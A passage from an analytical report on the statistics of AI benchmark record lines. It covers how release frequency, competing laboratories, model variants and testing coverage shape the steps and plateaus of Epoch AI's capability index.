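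But a quantile depends on how many weak models are in the pool, so it can shift when testers change their policy on which models to test. If they had added 24 small models, all scoring below 142, to the 24 from spring 2026, the 90th percentile would have dropped from 158.4 to 155.9 (own arithmetic). The record line and the mean of the ten best would not have changed.

Some analysts choose a group of leading models and plot every model in it. In Epoch AI's study of whether capabilities have accelerated, one version of the data, "named releases", contains only the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without minor variants. This version isn't limited to record scores, so the dots can go down as well as up. Claude Opus 4, for example, came out five weeks after o3 and scored 4 points less. The named releases show how quickly the three laboratories' main products are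 improving, and Epoch AI reached the same broad conclusions with them as with the records.

For training compute, Epoch AI counts a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest at release. The same rule applied to ECI scores would select 22 of the 58 models released from January to 13 August 2026, of which only four are records (own arithmetic). A trend line through those 22 depends much less on any one model than a line through the four records, and it shows how fast models near the front are improving.

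Epoch AI prefers this definition to its earlier one because it is less sensitive to outliers and to models with little compute. An extreme outlier can stop later models from setting a record for years, but it takes up only one place in a top ten. An outlier can still distort a fitted line. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two systems for playing the board game Go, used so much compute for simulated games that including them lowers Epoch AI's estimate of recent growth from 4.2 times a year to 3.3. Epoch AI left them out of its main estimate.

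The number ten is a convention. The documentation of Epoch AI's model database used the top five in January 2025 and the top ten in July 2026. The choice seems to matter little for the slope of the trend. Epoch AI tried every cut-off from the single largest model to the top 20 and found that the growth rates stayed fairly stable. It also found no statistically significant differences between the top 5, 10 and 15 in a separate breakdown of what drives the growth in compute.

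## The mathematics of records: how often they come and how large they are

Some steps in a record line would appear even if AI systems never improved. If laboratories kept releasing models whose scores varied randomly around a fixed average, a lucky release would occasionally beat the best score so far. Statisticians have worked out how often this happens, how large the steps are, and how both change when the average rises.

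### Records without progress

Suppose n models have scores drawn independently from the same distribution, so the scores differ only by luck. The latest model sets a record if it has the highest of the n scores. All n models are equally likely to have the highest score, so the latest has it with probability 1/n. The first model always sets a record, the second does so with probability 1/2, and the hundredth with probability 1/100. This depends only on the order of the scores, so it holds for every distribution in which ties don't happen.

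Adding up these chances gives the expected number of records:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.58

Luck alone would give about 5.9 records for 200 models. About three of those come in the first 12 releases, and the second hundred releases add only 0.7. Franke, Wergen and Krug (2010) explain in *Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend* that records of this kind are also independent events, so knowing that the last release set a record doesn't change the odds for the next one. For the 230 models in Epoch AI's September 2026 table, luck alone would give 6.0 records, with a standard deviation of 2.1 (own arithmetic). The actual line has 19, counting LLaMA-65B, so luck alone explains it very poorly.

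Without progress, plateaus also get longer over time. If the nth model sets a record, that record still stands after m releases with probability n/m, so a record set by the hundredth release has a 50% chance of still standing at the two-hundredth. Wergen (2012) notes in the review *Records in stochastic processes* that the average wait between records is infinite because a few records stand for an enormously long time.

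The height of the steps depends on how quickly very high scores become rare. The simplest case is an exponential tail, where every extra β points make a score about 2.7 times rarer. Steps then become less frequent as the record rises, but each new record still beats the old one by β on average. If β is 2 ECI points, 200 releases would raise the record line by about 10 points in about five steps, even if the underlying models did not improve at all (own arithmetic).

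Rounding removes some records by turning narrow wins into ties. According to Wergen, if the tail is exponential and scores move in steps of Δ (measured in multiples of β), the record rate falls to (1 − e^(−Δ)) / Δ of its value without rounding. Scores on a 50-question test move in steps of 2 percentage points, so if β were also 2 points, about 63% of the records would remain (own arithmetic).

### Adding steady progress

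The linear drift model adds a constant rise to the luck. Release n scores

x_n = y_n + cβn

where y_n is random scatter from a fixed distribution, β is the scale of that scatter, and c is the drift per release in units of β. If c is 1, the average score rises by one β with every release.

According to Wergen's review, Yang suggested in 1975 that athletes break records so often partly because more people compete, and in the 1980s Ballerini and Resnick introduced the linear drift model to describe improving athletes. Gembris and colleagues later compared athletics results with what chance alone would produce, and they could not rule out that ability had stayed constant in 50% to 80% of track and field events.

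Climate researchers applied the same drift model to record temperatures. Wergen, Hense and Krug (2012), in *Record occurrence and record values in daily and monthly temperatures*, found 1.52 times as many record-high monthly averages at American weather stations between 2000 and 2010 as a stable climate would produce. The model predicted 1.44 ± 0.13 times as many.

For most kinds of scatter the record probability has no simple formula. An exception is the Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of scatter below y is

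F(y) = exp(−e^(−y/β))

The Gumbel distribution has an exponential upper tail and a standard deviation of 1.28β, where β is its scale parameter. It is a natural choice here because the distribution of the highest of many independent draws approaches a Gumbel if the draws have a normal or exponential tail. A laboratory makes this kind of selection when it trains many versions of a model and releases the best one.

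To find the chance that release n is a record, suppose its scatter is y. The model released i places earlier had an average score icβ lower, so it scored below release n with probability F(y + icβ). For the Gumbel distribution, adding icβ to y is the same as raising F(y) to a power:

F(y + icβ) = F(y)^(e^(−ic))

Release n has to beat all n − 1 earlier models, so their probabilities multiply and their exponents add up. The result is F(y)^S, where

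S = e^(−c) + e^(−2c) + … + e^(−(n−1)c)

The last step is to average over y. The quantity u = F(y) is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the average is the integral of u^S from 0 to 1, which is 1 / (1 + S). Since 1 + S is a geometric series, the record probability is

p_n = (1 − e^(−c)) / (1 − e^(−nc))

The sum 1 + S works like a count of contenders. Release n counts as one, the model before it as e^(−c), the one before that as e^(−2c), and so on. Without drift every old model counts fully, the sum is n, and the 1/n law returns. With drift, old models soon stop mattering, the sum settles at 1 / (1 − e^(−c)), and the record probability settles at

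p = 1 − e^(−c)

So with steady progress records keep coming at a constant rate, while without progress they become ever rarer.

### The average step and its floor

In the long run the record line must rise as fast as the average new release. Each release adds cβ to the average, but only a share p of releases set records, so the average record has to raise the line by cβ / p. If laboratories release λ models a year and the average rises by v points a year, the drift per release is v/λ, and c is v/(λβ). Then

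average step = (v/λ) / (1 − e^(−v/(λβ)))

The table below uses v = 14, Epoch AI's measurement of the yearly rise in the ECI frontier since September 2024, and an illustrative β of 2 points. The last column gives the height of the record line above the average new release, using a formula derived below. All the figures are this report's own calculations.

| Releases a year | Drift per release | Share that set records | Records a year | Average step | Height of the record line |
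|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.50 | 83% | 3.3 | 4.2 | 0.4 |
| 12 | 1.17 | 44% | 5.3 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 60 | 0.23 | 11% | 6.6 | 2.1 | 4.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.7% | 7.0 | 2.0 | 9.9 |

With four releases a year, the average improves so much from one release to the next that most set a record, and the typical step between records is a little more than the average's improvement since the last release. The typical step falls from 4.2 points at four releases a year to 2.6 at 12, 2.1 at 60 and 2.0 at 1,000.

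The step can't fall below β. When releases are frequent, the average barely moves between one release and the next, so a new model can only set a record by being unusually good for its time. The margin by which such outliers win averages about β, as it does without progress. A good approximation for frequent releases is

average step ≈ β + half the drift per release

At 60 releases a year, this gives 2 + 0.12, or about 2.1. More frequent releases therefore reduce the part of the step that comes from waiting, but not the part that comes from the spread between models, some of which is measurement error.

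The floor also gives a rough upper limit for β. From o1-mini to Claude Fable 5, the average step on the ECI was 2.15 points, so in this model β can't be much above that. The limit is loose because the average comes from only 12 steps. The same average barely constrains λ, since it would fit about 50 releases a year if β is 2.0 and about 22 if β is 1.8 (own arithmetic).

How long a record lasts doesn't depend on the release rate at all. Each later release fails to beat it with probability e^(−c), so the chance that it survives for t years is

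(e^(−c))^(λt) = e^(−vt/β)

More releases mean more attempts, but each attempt is less likely to succeed, and the two effects cancel. With v = 14 and β = 2, about one record in ten lasts at least four months. GPT-4 led for nearly a year, which Bogaart and colleagues describe as the longest lead of any model. A lead that long would have a probability of 0.1%, or about 23% if v were 3 points a year, the rate at which the line rose between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (own arithmetic).

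### How much the steps vary

The average hides a wide range. Gouet, Lafuente and colleagues (2020), in *Exact and asymptotic properties of δ-records in the linear drift model*, derived the probability that a release beats the old record by more than a margin δ. For Gumbel scatter and a long series of releases, it is

1 / (1 + e^(δ/β) / (e^c − 1))

At δ = 0, the formula equals the record probability 1 − e^(−c). Dividing the formula by that probability gives the share of steps taller than δ.

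With 12 releases a year and the same v and β, half the steps are below 2.1 points, 14% are below half a point, and 9% are above six. With 60 releases a year, half are below 1.5 points, 20% are below half a point, and 6% are above six. The 17 actual steps from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 have a similar spread, with a median of 2.0 points, three steps below half a point, and two above six (own arithmetic).

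This comparison is rough, because the real line sped up partway through and the model assumes a constant pace. Still, at a constant pace, about one step in 17 would be expected to exceed six points, so a tall step is not enough to show that progress has changed speed. A run of small steps is also not enough to show a slowdown, because under the formula steps below half a point are about twice as common as steps above six.

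Borovkov (1999), in *On records and related processes for sequences with trends*, derived the long-run distributions of step sizes and waiting times under a linear trend. Individual steps and plateaus keep varying, but their distributions settle, so the constant averages in the table are part of a more general pattern.

Records come more often at the start of a chart, because the first few releases have few earlier models to beat. After n releases, the record rate is higher than the long-run rate by a factor of 1 / (1 − e^(−nc)). At 60 releases a year, the excess is about 45% after ten releases and 3% after thirty, or six months (own arithmetic). A chart that begins at an arbitrary date therefore shows extra records in its first months.

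### How far the record line stands above the average

The same power rule gives the distance between the record line and the average new release. Just after a release, the best score so far is below a height x, measured from the average of the newest release, only if every model so far is below it. The probability is the product of F(x), F(x + cβ), F(x + 2cβ) and so on, which comes to

F(x)^(1 / (1 − e^(−c)))

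By the power rule, this is the same Gumbel distribution moved upward by

height = −β ln(1 − e^(−c))

The record line rises at the same speed as the average release's score, staying 1.6 points above it at 12 releases a year and 4.4 points above it at 60.

If an industry goes from 12 releases a year to 60, its record line therefore ends up about 2.8 points higher than it otherwise would be, even if the underlying pace stays at 14 points a year. That is about two and a half months of progress. If the change happened within a single year, the line would rise by 16.8 points that year and by 14 points a year afterwards, keeping the extra 2.8 points (own arithmetic).

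The formula measures the distance on release days. An average over every day also includes the lag that builds up between releases, which makes the gain from more frequent releases slightly larger, about 3.2 points.

A single increase in the release rate raises the record line once, while continuous growth in the rate makes the line steeper for as long as the growth lasts. When releases are frequent, the line's height above the average release is roughly β ln(λβ/v), so each doubling of the release rate adds β ln 2, or 1.4 points when β is 2. If the number of releases doubled every year, the record line would rise by about 15.4 points a year, while the average release would improve by 14.

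Yang's model of sport produces the same effect without any improvement. *Records in a changing world* (Krug, 2007) describes the model's main result, that the record rate becomes constant if the number of contenders grows exponentially. If the number doubles every year, about half of the contenders so far belong to the latest year, so that year has about an even chance of producing the best result ever. An analyst can't tell from record dates alone whether a field is growing or improving, but can tell from the average score, which stays flat in Yang's model.

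### Which releases count

The formulas treat every release as a serious attempt at the record, but many models are small or cheap by design and need a lower weight. Under the power rule, a model whose expected score is D points below that of the leading releases counts as e^(−D/β) of a leading release. With β at 2, a model 5 points behind counts as 0.08 of a release, and one 12 points behind counts as 0.0025. About 400 models that far behind would have the effect of one flagship (own arithmetic).

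The choice of release rate λ affects the predicted height of the record line more than the predicted average step. Epoch AI's table gained 58 models between January and 13 August 2026, equivalent to about 94 releases a year. Counting only the 22 that ranked among the ten best at release gives about 36 a year. The higher rate predicts an average step of 2.1 points and a record line height of 5.3 points, and the lower rate predicts 2.2 and 3.5 points (own arithmetic).

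The actual distance between the record line and the average model was 11.6 points in spring 2026, much more than either figure. The full set of models therefore doesn't look like a single Gumbel distribution with a β of 2. It has a long lower tail of models that were never going to lead and barely affect the record line. Analysts using the formulas should estimate β from models near the front, not from the full set.

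Laboratories also choose when to launch, and may hold a model back if it wouldn't beat the leader. Abandoning such a model doesn't affect the record line, since a release below the record never changes it. But λ has to include abandoned attempts, which outsiders seldom hear about. Counting only public releases would therefore underestimate λ and overestimate the share of attempts that set records.

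If laboratories make many attempts but release a model only when it beats the current record by at least 1 point, the record line has fewer, larger steps but the same slope. The margin above that threshold still averages about β, so with β at 2 the average step grows from about 2 points to about 3, and records come about every 78 days instead of every 52 (own arithmetic). A record line in which small steps are rare may therefore reflect launch policy more than the pace of research.

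### Releases that build on one another

The model also assumes that the luck in one release is independent of the luck in the next. In practice laboratories reuse good methods, so a good release is likely to be followed by another. Two versions of one system, such as o3 and o3-pro, are even less independent.

The extreme case is a random walk, in which each release starts from the previous score and moves up or down by a random amount. Wergen gives the expected number of records as about √(4n/π), which is 16 for 200 releases (own arithmetic). Independent draws would give 5.9. A random walk has no built-in tendency to rise, yet it produces nearly as many records as the ECI line. The number of records is therefore weak evidence of a steady drift if each model inherits the strengths of the last. However, a random walk is as likely to fall as to rise, and the scores of the best new models on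 the ECI have not fallen.

Wergen also compared the formula for groups of independent random walks with American share prices. The best-performing share in a group set fewer records than the formula predicted. He tentatively suggested that this is because shares move together, so a group behaves like a smaller number of independent shares. If laboratories adopt each other's methods or buy similar chips, the same would apply to them, and the λ in the formulas should be smaller than the number of serious releases.

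The record rate can be stable even when releases depend on one another. Gouet, López and Sanz (2015), in *Records from stationary observations subject to a random trend*, proved long-run limits for cases where the scatter is dependent and the trend moves at random. Their theorems assume that the general pattern of the scatter stays the same over time, so they don't cover periods when the spread between models is shrinking or growing, as it did on the ECI in 2023 and 2024.

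### What the tails do to the floor

The Gumbel distribution has no upper limit, though high scores become about 2.7 times rarer with each additional β. Real scatter may be more limited, because no model can score above 100% on a single test and laboratories with similar budgets may not be able to get far ahead of one another. Wergen reports that Einmahl and Magnus found signs of an absolute limit in most of the track and field events they studied.

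Franke and colleagues worked out how the record rate depends on the tail of the scatter when the drift per release is small. With bounded scatter, the rate falls more slowly than the drift, so the steps keep shrinking as releases become more frequent. With normal scatter, the steps also shrink, but extremely slowly. With heavy tails, where extreme scores are much more common than in a Gumbel distribution, more frequent releases eventually make the average step larger, because each extra release is another chance of a very large outlier.

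The next table gives the average step, in ECI points, for three kinds of scatter, all with a standard deviation of 2.57 points and progress of 14 points a year. Uniform scatter is a simple bounded case in which every value within a fixed range is equally likely. The figures are this report's own arithmetic, by numerical integration for the last two rows.

| Scatter | 4 releases a year | 12 releases a year | 60 releases a year |
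|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | 4.2 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| Normal | 4.3 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Uniform | 4.3 | 2.5 | 1.1 |

The shape of the tail hardly affects the average step height at rates up to about one release a month. At 60 releases a year, the average step is almost twice as tall with Gumbel scatter as with uniform scatter. The floor at β is therefore a property of exponential tails. For other tails, it is safer to conclude that steps shrink much more slowly than the time between releases. Even with uniform scatter, five times as many releases only halve the average step.

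In European temperature data from 1980 to 2010, the drift model predicted the number of record highs and lows well. It predicted their size well in summer but badly in winter, when temperatures are skewed toward extreme cold. Record values depend on the tail of the distribution, so a model can get the number of records right and still get the size of the steps wrong.

The timing of records gives some evidence of how heavy the tails of the scatter are. Wergen, Franke and Krug (2011), in *Correlations between record events in sequences of random variables*, found that a record does not change the chance of another at the next release if the scatter is Gumbel, lowers it if the scatter is normal or bounded, and raises it if the scatter has heavy tails. Since o1-mini, ECI tenures have averaged 53 days with a standard deviation of about 25 days, whereas independent records would give a standard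 deviation of about 50 (own arithmetic). Lighter tails would produce this regularity, but so would laboratories spacing out their launches, and twelve tenures are too few to tell which explanation is right.

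## Release frequency and the number of competing laboratories

A record stands until a laboratory releases a better model, so how long it lasts depends on how often laboratories release models and how many of them can compete. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led the ECI for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024. The next-longest leads were 98 days for o1, 96 for o1-mini and 84 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from Claude 3 Opus to June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks.

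These figures depend on the release dates used and on which models count as records. In the September 2026 table, o1 leads for 104 days, because the table dates Gemini 2.5 Pro, which overtook it, to 31 March 2025 rather than 25 March. Epoch AI's remark that no leader since GPT-4 has lasted 100 days or more holds only with the earlier date. Counting one leader per release day, Epoch AI's edition has 16 leaders after GPT-4 and the September table has 17 (own arithmetic), because Claude Fable 5 is not a record in Epoch AI's edition.

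### What a seven-week lead does to the chart

The average step is the average slope times the average tenure, so shorter tenures mean lower steps unless progress speeds up to match. At 14 points a year, the frontier moves 13.5 points in 352 days but 1.9 points in seven weeks. Shorter tenures also mean shorter plateaus. On a chart 15 centimetres wide that runs from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5, GPT-4's plateau takes up 4.5 centimetres and a seven-week plateau about 6 millimetres (own arithmetic). A line made of short plateaus and low steps looks almost like a sloping line, even if the pace of progress never changed.

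*GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, in The Decoder, describes the recent jumps as faster but smaller than GPT-4's and those at the start of the reasoning era. That fits the September table, where the 11 steps after o1 average 1.8 points (own calculation), well below the steps to o1-mini and o1. But the four steps before o1-mini were smaller still.

The Decoder also writes that the lead has "changed hands" 17 times. In the September table, the record passed from one laboratory to another in nine of these cases, and OpenAI beat its own record in the other eight. OpenAI held the record for 1,020 of the 1,183 days (86%) between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5. The median lead is 49 days for a model and 84 days for a laboratory (own arithmetic).

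### A record line for each laboratory

Only OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have set records since GPT-4. A separate record line can be drawn for each of the three, showing the best score so far among its own models. OpenAI's line starts with GPT-4, Google's with PaLM 2-L in May 2023 and Anthropic's with Claude 2 in July 2023. All the figures below are this report's own calculations from the September 2026 table.

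| Line | Steps | Largest step | Average step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 13 | 7.59 (o1-mini) | 2.7 | 87 days |
| Google | 10 | 10.24 (Gemini 1.5 Pro, May 2024) | 4.2 | 118 days |
| Anthropic | 13 | 7.51 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 3.3 | 82 days |
| All laboratories | 17 | 6.64 (o1-mini) | 2.1 | 70 days |

The combined line's largest step and average step are both smaller than those of any single laboratory's line. The three laboratories' lines have 36 steps in total, but only 17 of these appear on the combined line: 12 of OpenAI's 13, three of Anthropic's 13 and two of Google's 10. Google's 10-point step is missing because Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 127.17, 1.63 points below the record GPT-4o had set the day before.

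That 10-point step from Gemini 1.0 Pro to Gemini 1.5 Pro is probably too tall even for Google's own line. Google released a larger model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, between the two. Ultra would probably have split the step, but it isn't in the table.

A model can't make a taller step on the combined line than on its own laboratory's line, because the overall record is always at least as high as the laboratory's own best. The difference between the two steps is the distance by which the laboratory trailed before the launch:

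step on the combined line = step on the laboratory's own line − gap to the record before the launch

The next table applies this to the nine records that passed between laboratories (own arithmetic).

| Record | Step on own line | Gap before launch | Step on combined line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 5.44 | 5.12 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Apr 2024) | 1.42 | 0.32 | 1.10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.49 | 2.29 | 1.20 |
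| o1-mini | 7.59 | 0.95 | 6.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Mar 2025) | 8.44 | 6.48 | 1.96 |
| o3 | 4.39 | 1.96 | 2.43 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7.22 | 4.45 | 2.77 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 4.78 | 2.77 | 2.01 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.75 | 3.98 | 0.77 |

On average, these models improved on their own laboratory's best by 5.3 points and on the overall record by 2.1. The difference was most extreme for Claude 3 Opus, which was a large advance for Anthropic but barely shows on the combined line because almost all of the gain was catching up with GPT-4.

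Models from Google and Anthropic have made the record line smoother but not much higher. OpenAI's models alone would produce 13 steps averaging 2.7 points. Adding Google's raises the count to 15 and lowers the average to 2.4, and adding Anthropic's gives the actual 17 steps and 2.1 points. Averaged over every day from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5, the combined line is only 0.2 points above OpenAI's own line. If three equally strong laboratories each launched ten times a year, the drift model from the previous section would put their combined line about 1.8 points above any single laboratory's line (own arithmetic). The actual gap is smaller because OpenAI was so often ahead. These scores can't show whether competition led OpenAI to release its models sooner.

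### How a rival splits a step

OpenAI released o1 on 17 December 2024 and o3 on 16 April 2025. OpenAI's own line rises in one step of 4.39 points after 120 days. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in between, with a score of 144.63, so the combined line rises in two steps, one of 1.96 points after 104 days and one of 2.43 points 16 days later. Both lines start and end at the same scores on the same dates, so they have the same average slope and differ only in the number and size of their steps.

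The split depended on the order of the launches. If Google had released the same model three weeks later, after o3, it would have set no record, and the combined line would have kept OpenAI's single step. Google set the record even though its best earlier model was 6.48 points behind o1, because Gemini 2.5 Pro improved on that earlier model by 8.44 points.

In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro split OpenAI's 4.78-point step on the record line, from GPT-5 Pro to GPT-5.2 Pro, into steps of 2.77 and 2.01 points. A rival can also remove one of the leader's steps from the line. OpenAI's August 2024 version of GPT-4o beat the company's previous best by a quarter of a point, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet already had a higher score.

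### Three ways to get more and smaller steps

Suppose the laboratory that gains one point a month launches a model every four months. Its record line then rises in steps of 4 points. The steps shrink to 2 points if it launches every two months instead, or if it follows each model two months later with a "pro" version that scores 2 points higher. If it keeps its four-month schedule but an equally good rival launches midway between its releases, their combined record line also rises in steps of 2 points.

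The record line is identical in all three cases, although the first laboratory is launching new models more often, the second has gained a competitor and the third is selling an extra version of the same model. If the rival or the pro version always came out on the same day as the main model, the steps would stay at 4 points. Readers can distinguish the three cases by looking at release dates and each laboratory's own line.

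#### One laboratory releasing more often

The number of days on which a laboratory released at least one model listed in the September 2026 table is a rough measure of how often it launches. The 2026 figures are scaled up to a full year from 1 January to 13 August (own arithmetic).

| Laboratory | Launch days a year: 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Models per launch day: 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
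| OpenAI | 8 | 10 | 10 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Google | 6 | 12 | 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Anthropic | 4 | 6 | 11 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The three laboratories together had 18 launch days in 2024, 28 in 2025, and a rate of about 31 a year in 2026. But many of these launches could not have set a record. Google had 12 launch days in 2025 and beat its own best score on only four of them. Many of the other eight were launches of Flash models, its smaller and cheaper line.

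The time between a laboratory's own records is therefore a better measure of how often it releases models, and Anthropic is the clearest example. From Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it beat its own best every 120 days on average, by an average of 5.1 points. From then until Claude Fable 5, it did so every 59 days, by 2.6 points. Its steps halved because it released smaller improvements more often, while its yearly gain hardly changed, at 15.5 points in the first period and 16.1 in the second (own arithmetic).

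OpenAI's steps shrank because it set records more often and because its progress slowed. From o1-mini to o3, it raised its own record every 108 days by an average of 5.2 points, and from o3 to GPT-5.5 Pro every 53 days by an average of 2.1 points. The shorter interval alone would have reduced the average step to about 2.6 points. The rest of the drop came from slower progress, which fell from 17.6 to 14.4 points a year (own arithmetic). The first rate is uncertain because that period contains only two steps.

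#### More laboratories near the top

The next table shows how far the second, third and fourth laboratories trailed the leader at the end of June each year, based on each laboratory's best score up to that date (own calculations).

| End of June | Leader | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | OpenAI, 126.19 | Google, −11.5 | Meta, −16.5 | Technology Innovation Institute, −22.3 |
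| 2024 | Anthropic, 130.00 | OpenAI, −1.2 | Google, −2.8 | Alibaba, −4.7 |
| 2025 | OpenAI, 147.51 | Google, −1.7 | Anthropic, −4.5 | DeepSeek, −5.5 |
| 2026 | Anthropic, 162.48 | OpenAI, −0.8 | Google, −7.9 | Alibaba, −8.9 |

The leading laboratories' scores converged between 2023 and 2024, when OpenAI went from having no serious rival to having three within 5 points. The gaps have since widened. In June 2026 only OpenAI was within 5 points of Anthropic. By 13 August the Chinese laboratory Moonshot had come within 5.2 points and Google within 5.4, gaps equal to roughly four and a half months of progress at 14 points a year. On this index, a growing number of laboratories near the top therefore can't explain why steps have stayed small since 2025.

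The AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University, reaches a different conclusion from a different measure. It uses the Arena, a website where people see two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which and vote for the one they prefer. The votes produce chess-style ratings, in which only the differences between models matter. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025) found that the gap between the top two models fell from 4.9% in 2023 to 0.7% in 2024, and the gap between the first and tenth fell from 11.9% to 5.4%. These percentages have no clear meaning because the scale's zero is arbitrary, but both gaps clearly narrowed.

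Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) reports that in early 2023 OpenAI's best model was rated 1,322 and Google's 1,117. By March 2026, Anthropic (1,503), xAI (1,495), Google (1,494) and OpenAI (1,481) were within 22 points of each other, compared with about 97 points between the top four in the previous year's report. By the usual chess formula, the higher-rated model would win 76% of votes at the 2023 gap, 64% at 97 points and 53% at 22 points (own arithmetic).

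At the end of March 2026, the same four companies were 6.5 points apart on the ECI, equivalent to more than five months of progress, and OpenAI was first instead of last (own arithmetic). The two measures probably differ because voters judge short exchanges, where two very capable models may be hard to tell apart, while the ECI includes benchmarks that are still too hard for most models. Stanford HAI also cites research by Singh and colleagues suggesting that an Arena rating partly reflects adaptation to the platform. How close the leading companies look therefore depends on the chart. If the laboratories kept launching models at the same rate, a record line drawn from Arena ratings would have smaller steps and more changes of leader than one drawn from the ECI.

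#### More variants per launch

OpenAI is the only one of the three laboratories that has increased the number of models it releases per launch day. It now often releases a main model with smaller "mini" and "nano" versions, a more expensive "Pro" version, or both. The smaller versions have almost no effect on the record line. Only one of them, o1-mini, has set a record, and o1-preview, released the same day, would otherwise have set it.

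OpenAI's five Pro models matter more. Without them, the record line would have 15 steps instead of 17, and the average step would be 2.4 points instead of 2.1 (own arithmetic). Two of the models, o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro, came out about two months after the standard versions and added small steps. The other three, GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro, came out on the same day as the standard versions, so they made existing steps higher but added no new ones. They scored 1.8, 2.1 and 3.0 points more than the standard versions, respectively.

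GPT-5.5 Pro's higher score also made the next record's gain smaller. Without GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5 would have raised the record by 3.81 points, from GPT-5.5's 158.67, instead of by 0.77 (own arithmetic). A chart that leaves out Pro models because they are too expensive for most users would therefore show Claude Fable 5 as one of the larger advances instead of one of the smallest.

Some model variants never appear on a chart. Stanford HAI describes a concern about the Arena, also from Singh and colleagues, that developers may be able to test or swap versions out of public view. Such versions would be extra attempts at the record, like models that laboratories abandon before launch.

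### Which models get tested

A model can set a record only if somebody tests it. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results to include a model in the ECI, which leaves out some important models. The data file used for the tenure figures lists OpenAI's o1-pro and GPT-5-Codex, and an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, without scores. Epoch AI writes in its FAQ that when a model is missing, the organization is most likely still trying to obtain more scores for it.

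One of these gaps affects the split step described above. OpenAI released o1-pro, an enhanced version of o1, to developers on 19 March 2025, before Gemini 2.5 Pro came out. If o1-pro scored any higher than o1, o1 would have held the record for 92 days instead of 104, and the line would have one more record. But if it scored 2 points higher, Gemini 2.5 Pro would not have set a record (own arithmetic). The other Pro models scored between 0.3 and 3.0 points above the standard versions, so either outcome is possible.

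Epoch AI tests leading models first, so its coverage of smaller models is less complete. The index covered 168 models when Epoch AI published the tenure figures and 230 in the September table. Only 18 of the added models came out after mid-June, so more than 40 were older (own arithmetic). Adding these older models changed the scatter plot, but the number of records up to GPT-5.5 Pro stayed at 17.

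Coverage used to be much worse. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022), Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues studied 3,765 benchmarks in language processing and computer vision. Their data came from Papers With Code, a public repository that was then the largest collection of benchmark scores. Only 1,935 of these benchmarks (51%) had results from three or more dates. A benchmark with results from only one or two dates can have at most one step on its record line, however fast the field was improving.

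Ott and colleagues also estimated how many records Papers With Code had missed. They picked 20 datasets at random, found 7,595 papers that introduced or cited them, and checked 365 of the citing papers by hand. Fourteen reported a new record, whether or not the repository had captured it, which implies about 291 record-setting papers in all. The repository had 95, or about a third. With only 14 such papers in the sample, the true share could be anywhere from about a fifth to a half (own arithmetic).

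Leaving a record out of a chart merges two steps into one larger step, whereas releases from competing laboratories can split a large step into smaller ones. If a chart of the ECI kept a random third of its records, it would show about six steps averaging around 6 points instead of 17 averaging 2.1 (own arithmetic). These figures are approximate because some models that fell short of the real record would count as records on the sparser chart. A reader of that chart could easily conclude that AI advances by rare breakthroughs.

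This makes it hard to interpret the shapes that Ott and colleagues found in 1,079 record lines, each with at least five entries over at least a year. Of these, 460 rose continuously, 378 levelled off early, and 241 stayed flat for a long time and then shot up. Ott and colleagues warn that a flat stretch may mean that a technique had stalled, that scores had reached the benchmark's ceiling, or that researchers had lost interest in the benchmark. If researchers had lost interest, the jump at the end may include several years of progress that nobody had measured on that test.

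New benchmarks still start with few results. ARC-AGI-3, launched on 25 March 2026, puts AI agents into unfamiliar interactive environments where they must work out the goals without instructions. Human testers could solve all the environments, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that every frontier model scored below 1% at launch, and scores have since risen a long way. ARC Prize published its next analysis of new models on 1 May, covering GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The ECI table has 14 models from the weeks in between (own arithmetic). ARC Prize may have tested more of them without writing about it, but a record line for those weeks can only include the models it chose to run.

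Leaderboard rules also limit which scores can become records. ARC Prize counts a score as verified only if it ran the model on the hidden test set itself, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. The leaderboard includes results from two harnesses, the software that connects a model to the test. The Standard harness passes on notes that the model chose to keep, while the Provider Adapter harness preserves more of the model's earlier reasoning. A chart that mixes the two could show a step when testers switch harnesses, even if the model is the same.

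A composite index such as the ECI is less exposed to these problems because it combines many tests, so a model with no ARC-AGI-3 result can still get a score from the others. A missing result usually moves the model's dot a little or makes its score less certain. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, for example, scores 143.82 with a 90% interval from 140.52 to 157.77. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released five days later, has a narrower interval, from 145.24 to 148.25.

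## Grouping scores by month, quarter or year

Many charts of AI progress show one value per month, quarter or year instead of one per model. This grouping, called binning, makes a long table easier to read. But "binning" can refer to several calculations, so two analysts can bin the same scores and get one chart that never falls and another that falls often.

### Four calculations with one name

Take a period that starts just after date b and ends on date e. An analyst can plot any of four numbers for it:

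- The record at the end of the period is M(e), the height of the record line on the last day.
- The best release is the highest score among the models that came out during the period.
- The mean release is the average score of those models.
- The gain is M(e) − M(b), the amount by which the record line rose during the period.

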